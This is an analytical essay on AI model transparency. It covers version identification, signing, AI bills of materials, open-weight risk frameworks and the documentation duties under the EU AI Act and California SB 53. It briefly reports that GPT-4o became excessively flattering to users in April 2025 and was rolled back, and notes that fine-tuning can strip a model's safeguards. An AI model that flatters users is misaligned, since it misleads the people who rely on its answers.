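*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public, from training data to usage policies. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers see this as a decline in transparency, but the two averages are hard to compare because they also made the questions stricter and kept only nine unchanged.

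The five companies whose main model had open weights averaged about 50, and the eight others about 35. Most of that lead comes from IBM, which scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Without IBM, the open developers' average falls to about 39. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far better known, averaged 30. Writer, which doesn't release the weights of its main model, scored 72 and disclosed that the model cost about $7–8 million to build.

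The scores partly reflect how much effort companies put into reporting. Seven companies, including IBM, AI21 Labs and Meta, prepared their own reports, while the index team had to search for information about DeepSeek and Alibaba. But Meta still scored low, so effort doesn't fully explain the scores. Open developers also get some points almost automatically, because anyone can read basic facts such as size and architecture in a model's configuration file. All five open developers did well on these facts, while Google and OpenAI got no points for them.

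Few of the 100 questions are about versions. One is whether the company publishes a change log, and all 13 companies did. Another is whether it discloses a versioning protocol, but six did not, including DeepSeek and Meta. A high score is therefore mainly evidence of disclosure.

### From the tested model to the user's model

Even the best safety report describes one version of a model, and it helps a hospital only if the hospital runs that version. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, call a link that outsiders can check between the two a chain of custody. A reader who relies on a safety report is implicitly arguing as follows:

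1. The report names the model that its authors tested.
2. That name refers to one fixed set of files.
3. The user runs those files.
4. Therefore the report's results apply to the user's model.

Many reports name only a product line. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 discusses `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while the company's API offers dated versions such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The report doesn't state which of these OpenAI tested. A report on an open model is similarly unclear if it names only `example-lab/heron-7b`. Including the full commit identifier, or the hashes of the weights, tokenizer, configuration and chat template, would identify the version tested.

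Even when a developer names the exact version it evaluated, some results may come from other versions. Anthropic states that it evaluated the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a reasonable way to estimate the worst case, though those scores don't describe the released model.

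A model's name can also stay the same when its files change. DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in nineteen months. The same thing happened on a hub with the Gemma 4 templates and the June update of heron-7b. A published hash solves this problem by identifying the exact files.

The user may also run something other than the tested files. Together AI, which runs open models for customers, discloses that it serves OpenAI's `gpt-oss-120b` with the weights in a compact format called MXFP4. Groq serves the same model without disclosing the precision of the weights. Someone who downloads a model can check the hashes of their files against those in the safety report, but customers of a hosting service can't, because they never receive the files. Replicate comes closest to solving this problem. It identifies each hosted version by a hash of its contents and keeps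 old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall rightly regard this as proof that fixed versions are practical, but customers still rely on Replicate to report the hash honestly.

Someone who breaks into a developer's account and replaces the weights can probably also replace the hash on the model card. A digital signature protects against this if the signing key is stored elsewhere, because the intruder can't produce a valid signature for the new files.

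Even with all three premises corrected, the conclusion depends on the user's conditions resembling those of the test. A model that refuses nearly all dangerous requests in English with the developer's standard instruction may refuse fewer in Swahili without it, even though the hashes would match in both cases.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard rating how well companies disclose changes to the models they serve. They scored nine companies that offer their own models, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, on 29 questions worth up to 37 points. They also scored seven hosting services, such as AWS Bedrock and Replicate, on four separate questions.

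The nine companies averaged 16.4 points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8, though Meta's service was open only to some users for part of the study. All nine gave their models versioned names, and five documented how to pin one. Seven published safety figures. But none linked its usage policy to particular model versions, and none let outsiders confirm that the model being served was the one in the safety evaluation.

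That last zero depends on how strictly one reads the question. The scorecard's question is whether outsiders can use public information to map the served model to a published evaluation. Anthropic arguably passes, because it documents fixed identifiers and names the version it tested. In their analysis, however, Abraham and Bucknall require proof that the served weights, system prompt and safety filters match the evaluated ones, which is much harder to provide and which no company offers. The result is still important, because customers who can't check must take the company's word, but it doesn't show that any company served a different model from the one it tested.

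One person assigned the scores, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported them. The scores cover only public information, so a company may keep excellent internal records and still score poorly.

Abraham and Bucknall left out open weights without a hosted service, on the grounds that silent updates happen in hosted systems. This is only partly right. Nobody can change a file on a user's own disk from outside, but the next download by the same name can contain something different. It is therefore worth asking the scorecard's questions about an ordinary repository on Hugging Face:

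| Scorecard section | What the repository provides automatically | What the owner has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Versioning | a fixed identifier for every revision, and a way to look up what `main` or a tag refers to | nothing |
| Change log | a public list of changes that software can read | what each change does to behaviour and safety |
| Retirement of models | old and new versions side by side | a written policy, notice periods and defined terms |
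| Safety evaluation | nothing | the tested revision, the results, new tests after updates and a policy for each version |
| Reproducibility | user control over randomness, and a version the user can record | nothing |
| Monitoring | a searchable list of models | a licence that allows testing |

By a fairly generous count, the hub's own records are enough to answer "yes" to 11 of the 29 questions, provided that the owner hasn't squashed the history. Another 12 depend on what the owner writes, and two depend on whether the terms permit independent testing and whether the usage policy belongs to a particular version. None of the nine companies met the policy requirement, but a repository owner can meet it by storing the policy next to the weights, since each revision then has its own copy. The other four questions fit poorly. Two are about chatbots, one is about how long a company supports its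 models, and one is about notices of changes, which downloaders may have to arrange for themselves.

Most of the companies publish safety results but can't show that these apply to the model they serve, whereas a hub repository identifies its files exactly but often has no safety results for them. A developer who releases downloadable weights and runs safety tests can link the results to the exact files by adding one line to the report.

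### Signed models

Signing a model works like signing other software, but the files are very large. The signing tool computes a hash for each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. A user's software then recomputes the hashes and checks that the signature belongs to the expected developer. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that Sigstore, a widely used signing system, lets a developer sign with an existing online identity instead of guarding a permanent key, and records the signature in a public log.

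Hugging Face's commit identifiers already reveal accidental changes, and a signature adds evidence of who approved the files. This would help when a stranger takes over an abandoned account name, since the stranger couldn't sign as the old owner. Pinning to a commit also blocks the stranger's files, but it blocks the original developer's corrections too. Someone who checks signatures can accept new versions from the same developer and reject those from anyone else.

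The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). A common specification followed in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way for organisations to verify that models are authentic and unaltered. NVIDIA signs each version of the models it hosts in its own catalogue, NGC. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has also integrated the specification.

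This is evidence that large hubs can offer signing, and it comes from organisations that helped to build it. It is unknown how many users check the signatures, which give no protection unless someone checks them. There also seems to be no count of signed models on Hugging Face. NVIDIA already signs every version in its own catalogue. If it completes its purchase of Hugging Face, a much larger site that hosts most open models, it would be well placed to extend signing there.

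Derived models need their own signatures. Compressing a model, for example, changes its weight files, so the original signature no longer matches and whoever compressed it has to sign the new version. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that integrity checks accumulate over a model's life and become slow for models of a terabyte or more, and proposes computing the hashes on GPUs. At one gigabyte a second, hashing a 14-gigabyte model takes 14 seconds and hashing a one-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes. That delay would probably be acceptable once per download, but it could be a problem for a service that starts new servers all day.

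A new signature on a compressed copy identifies whoever made the copy. It doesn't show that they started from the right original unless they also record the original's hash and somebody can repeat the compression.

### Machine-readable lists of components

A signature covers one set of files, while an AI bill of materials can cover a whole product. Suppose a hospital uses 40 AI products and learns that an early revision of heron-7b had a faulty tokenizer. It could find the affected products in minutes if each product's bill of materials gave the exact model revision, not only the base model's name.

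Developers could produce basic lists cheaply. The OWASP GenAI Security Project has a free tool that generates one from any public model on Hugging Face and scores its completeness. Erfan and colleagues used this tool to study models with more than 100 downloads. The average score was 54 out of 100 and the highest was 69. Even these scores overstate how complete the lists are, because a fifth of the possible points are for required items such as the list's own serial number, which every list had.

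About 73% of the lists included a licence and 39% named a dataset. Only 211, or about one in 460, had a substantive description of the model. The researchers generated all the lists themselves, so the study measures how much information the hub contains, not how many developers publish bills of materials. The hub's programming interface returns a commit identifier for each model, so a tool can easily record the revision even if the model's card is empty.

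There is more evidence of work on AIBOM standards than of their use. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes how an open source community extended the SPDX format from software to AI. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a list of minimum contents for an AIBOM in May 2026, according to *AIBOM Fields Explained*, a guide by the software company Redwerk. A month later, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) argued that widespread adoption still required progress by both buyers and makers of AI products.

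Demand from buyers will probably matter most. If a hospital won't buy a product without a list, the vendor has a reason to ask the model's developer for the missing information. Volunteers who upload models have no such customers.

### A risk framework for open-weight developers

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) is a voluntary framework for how developers of the most capable open models should manage risk. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote it with Z.AI, which develops the GLM models.

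Before release, developers should estimate the worst that others could do with the weights, including by further training that removes safeguards. They should then choose between full release, restricted or staged release, and no release for now. They should publish detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data with the weights. If the training data, training method, architecture, use of tools or form of release changes materially, they should retest the affected parts.

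The retesting rule is the most relevant one here. It would arguably have covered Google's July template for Gemma 4, since the correction changed how the model used tools without changing the weights. But the framework doesn't define "material", so a developer could reasonably disagree. Abraham and Bucknall propose more specific triggers. A large change in measured abilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation, a smaller drift in answers would require updated documentation, and any change to a component such as the system prompt or tokenizer would require a public notice. They leave applying these triggers to open weights for later. The public notice would be the easiest part to automate on a hub, because the commit already shows which file changed.

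The framework recommends research methods for working out a model's ancestry from its weights, and hidden marks that identify copies. Both are useful for models whose makers conceal their origin, but Tse and colleagues acknowledge that people can defeat them with some effort. The framework doesn't recommend that developers publish a hash, a signature or a version label, so a developer could follow all of it and still publish a safety report that names only a model family.

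The omission matters more when a developer releases a model in stages. Z.AI let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before it widened access and then published the weights. In any staged release, the developer may keep training the model between stages, perhaps to correct problems the partners found. The public then needs to know whether the partners tested the published weights or an earlier version. The developer could give the partners a hash of the weight files at the start, without revealing anything about the weights, and anyone could later check it against the released files. The partners would also need access to the files, or other proof that the system they tested used them.

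### Is an exact version worth much without the rest?

Someone can know exactly which files a hospital runs without knowing whether the developer trained on stolen medical records or whether the model will recommend a lethal dose. Even a dangerous model can have a perfect commit history and a valid signature. Developers might even welcome rules about hashes as an easy alternative to disclosing their data.

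The first part of this objection is correct, and for some people it is decisive. A hash of the weights doesn't tell a novelist whether a model learned from her books. Researchers who want to understand why a model behaves as it does usually need the data and training code as well as the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that a rigorous science of the risks of open-weight models requires openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights.

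Disclosure and safety testing depend on knowing the version. A description of the training data is accurate only for the weights that came from that data. If two laboratories test "heron-7b" and only one finds that it gives dangerous medical advice, they first need to know whether they tested the same files. Rules about hashes could displace rules about data, which is a reason to demand both. Publishing a hash takes minutes, so it is a poor excuse for not describing the data.

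Lineage records are easy to overrate. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new data is harmless, so a hospital's model needs its own tests even if it descends from one that passed every safety test. The lineage record mainly helps the maker of the derived model decide what to test.

Exact versions matter more for open-weight models in one respect, because developers can't recall weights they have released. When users complained in April 2025 that GPT-4o had become excessively flattering, OpenAI restored the previous version on its servers. It can't do the same for downloaded copies of `gpt-oss-120b`, which Casper and colleagues report had over three million downloads a month. If somebody finds a serious fault in an open model, its developer can only warn people. If the warning includes the hashes of the affected files, people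 can check their own copies. A compressed or retrained copy won't match those hashes, even if it has the same fault.

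## Legal duties to document models and their versions

A developer who changes an open model mostly decides alone how much to tell users about the change. The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 are the two laws that limit this choice most directly. Both require documents about models, but neither prescribes version numbers or makes developers keep old weights online.

### Which models the AI Act covers

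The relevant EU duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or create images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP.

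For many language models, developers can estimate the training compute C from the number of parameters (weights) P and the number of training tokens D:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Suppose heron-7b has seven billion weights and its developer trained it on ten trillion tokens. Its training compute is then 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²), or 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about four times the threshold.

Few models are that large. Shortly before the duties began in August 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might exceed that threshold, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The hub had well over a million models by then.

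Under the EU AI Act, a developer who uploads their own model to a hub, rather than the hub itself, is the model's provider, even if the developer lives outside the EU. The Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include free ones. A company's free upload will usually qualify, but a student's may not. The European Commission leaves such questions to case-by-case assessment, and its guidelines don't bind the courts.

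### What open developers still have to do

Article 53 of the Act contains the main documentation duties, and the European Commission's *Article 53* gives the text in force since July 2026. The table combines it with the related duties in the guidelines:

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation up to date for the authorities | yes | no | yes |
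| Keep documentation up to date for companies that build on the model | yes | no | yes |
| Have a copyright policy | yes | yes | yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | yes | yes | yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | yes | no | yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | no | no | yes |

The technical documentation must cover training, testing and evaluation results. Developers of open models still have the two duties about training content because, as the European Commission notes, an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data or whether the developer respected copyright.

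A model counts as open here only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and distribute it. The licence can't ban commercial use or require a separate licence above a certain number of users. The developer can't charge for the model or offer it only on a site that shows advertisements, but may sell optional support. The guidelines are less clear about safety restrictions. One paragraph allows only conditions about attribution and sharing under similar terms, while a later one also accepts proportionate limits on dangerous uses.

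The developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage. The usage information has to include the model's capabilities and limitations and what others need to integrate it into their systems. A developer who uploads a large model with an empty card therefore probably doesn't qualify for the exemption. Few cards on the hub discuss limitations, so some developers who rely on the exemption may not meet its conditions.

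Models with systemic risk lose the exemption. The Act presumes such a risk when cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, although a provider can argue that its model is an exception. The exemption is based on the idea that an open release makes a model transparent enough, but the Commission considers an open licence insufficient for the most capable models. One good reason is that the weights don't show which dangers the developer tested for or what the tests found.

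An update can move a model into this class. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 16 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the limit. If the developer trains it on another trillion tokens, the total reaches 1.02 × 10²⁵. The developer then has to notify the Commission within two weeks and write the documentation it was previously exempt from, even if the repository's name and licence stay the same.

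### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act but left all these duties and the exemption in place. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it changed only a paragraph on codes of practice. The Commission still assesses whether a code is adequate, but can no longer make one generally valid throughout the EU. ACT, a trade group for small technology companies, lists the lack of relief for model providers among its disappointments in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026).

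The more important change in 2026 came on 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission, this deadline applies to a model throughout its life. A developer who uploaded a model in July 2025 and replaced its weights in 2026 would therefore still have until the 2027 deadline, but a new model released on the same day as the replacement would get no extra time.

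### The Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code the Commission published in July 2025. Its transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form. Companies that sign this chapter record the model's name and public versions, release dates, architecture, licence, intended uses, training data, computing resources and energy use. If the model is a modified version of another general-purpose model, they also name the original and, where necessary, its version.

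The form also includes evidence of the model's authenticity, where available, such as a secure hash. This evidence could provide part of the chain of custody, but signatories don't have to publish the form. Authorities can request the information they need, and companies building on the model receive only the parts intended for them.

When a signatory updates a model, it has to update the form and keep the earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. This rule covers only the documentation, so a company could delete the weights of an earlier version as long as it kept the documentation for them. The chapter exempts the same open models as Article 53, so their developers don't have to fill in the form or keep old copies of it.

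### One legal model, many revisions

Every commit on a hub creates a new revision, but the European Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run (the long first stage of training, which builds a model's general abilities) as the same model. This includes versions that the provider has trained further, compressed or merged.

The March and June weights of heron-7b are therefore legally the same model, and would be even if the developer had uploaded the June weights to a new repository called `heron-7b-v2`. If the developer instead pre-trained a model from scratch again and uploaded it under the old name, it would probably count as a new model.

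Under this broad definition, a provider cannot escape its duties by renaming a model, and developers do not have to write a full new set of documents for every small correction. But "documentation for heron-7b" could satisfy the Act without describing each public revision separately, so users may learn little from it about how the March and June weights differ.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

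The European Commission considers someone who modifies someone else's model to be a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For heron-7b, the threshold is a third of 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Retraining all seven billion weights on 100 million tokens uses 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁸, or 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is about 1/33,000 of the amount that would make someone a provider. Reaching the threshold would take more than 3.3 trillion tokens. A server with eight H100 chips would need about 410 days to do that much training, at the chip speed and utilisation that the Commission assumes in one of its examples.

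Modifiers who don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it use a fixed threshold. The threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those with systemic risk. For heron-7b it would be 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a quarter of the usual threshold. A modifier who used 5 × 10²² FLOP would count as a provider only because the original developer hadn't published enough information.

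Even with that information, the threshold is imprecise, because the guidelines accept estimates of training compute that are off by up to 30%. If the reported compute is 4.2 × 10²³, the true threshold could be anywhere from about 0.98 to 1.82 × 10²³.

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, and their copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the new data. If the original model has systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission and meet the additional duties for such models.

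The compute test is simple, but it can miss important changes. Removing a model's safeguards may take very little training and still make it much more dangerous. The guidelines call the one-third threshold "indicative", so someone who removes safeguards with less compute could still count as a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* supports this reading less, since it says modifiers become providers specifically when they exceed a third.

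The guidelines don't settle whether the "original model" in a long chain of derived models means the immediate parent. If it does, four people in a row could each add training equal to a quarter of the compute behind the model they started from, and none of them would be a provider, even though the last model would have about 2.4 times the compute of the model at the start of the chain.

### California's transparency reports

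California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers far fewer models. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. Heron-7b's total is about 1/240 of that threshold.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must give the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, along with the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A model card can serve as the report if it contains all this.

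SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, so a sufficiently large open model needs a report too. Unlike the AI Act's technical documentation, the report is public. But the law doesn't define "substantially modified" or require the developer to identify the exact files it assessed. Abraham and Bucknall describe a similar problem in Europe, where governance frameworks often rely on words such as "material" and "substantial" without clearly defining when a change requires disclosure or new tests.

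### Three changes to heron-7b

If heron-7b's developer corrects its chat template, it is still the same model in the EU. If the model were closed, the developer would have to update any instructions or test results that the correction made wrong. That duty could matter in practice, since one of Gemma 4's published scores rose by ten points in an update that didn't change the weights. Because heron-7b is open, its developer has no such duty, but the public usage information must still be clear enough for people to use the model. If heron-7b were a frontier model, California would probably not require a new report for fixing a missing marker, but a template that gave the model access to new tools would be a harder case.

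**The developer replaces the weights in the same repository.** The EU still treats the old and new weights as one model if the new weights come from the same pre-training run. The developer of a closed model would have to update its documentation, while the developer of an open model has to apply its copyright policy to any new training data and check whether the public summary needs an update. Neither has to add a tag, change the name or notify people whose software loads the model automatically. In California, replacing a frontier model's weights after substantial further training is the change most likely to require a new report, but the law sets no minimum amount of training or change in test scores for requiring one.

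A third party who fine-tunes a model on 100 million tokens and publishes the copy is almost certainly not a provider under the AI Act, and so has no duty under Article 53 to document anything. If they trained it on four trillion tokens, they would be a provider. They would then need a copyright policy and a summary of the new training data, even if they released the copy under a qualifying open licence. In California, they would become a frontier developer only if they used enough computing power themselves, so lightly fine-tuning someone else's frontier model would not make them one.

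### Is the open-source exemption justified?

One argument for the exemption is that a small team that gives its model away earns nothing from it, and might stop publishing if every update created legal work. The EU also expects open models to help research and economic growth. A third argument is that anyone can inspect and test the models' files.

The exemption depends on whether the model is open, not on the developer's size. A company with thousands of employees can use it for any qualifying model without systemic risk, while a three-person startup with a closed model can't. Concern for small developers would justify lighter duties for them whether or not their models are open.

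The argument against exempting open models from documentation duties is that companies that build products on them need the documentation. The AI Act requires it so that these companies can understand a model's limits and meet their own legal duties. A company that makes software for hospitals needs this information just as much when the model is open. It can find the number of layers in a configuration file, but not which medical questions the developer tested or what went wrong. The Commission accepts that open weights reveal too little about training data, and they also reveal too little about testing.

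The Omnibus may help some of these companies. For AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, the amended Article 25 requires the system's provider and the supplier of an AI model to agree in writing on the necessary information and assistance. Its exception for free and open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models. The European Union also made breaches of this duty subject to fines. The duty applies from December 2027 for some high-risk systems and from August 2028 for those in products such as medical devices. It is unclear how the requirement will work when the supplier has uploaded a model and never heard of the company using it.

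The EU could keep the exemption but require an open developer's usage information to name the revision it describes and list later changes that affect users. This would take much less work than full technical documentation and would help people who build on the original model. It would not help users of most fine-tuned copies, because the makers of those copies aren't providers.
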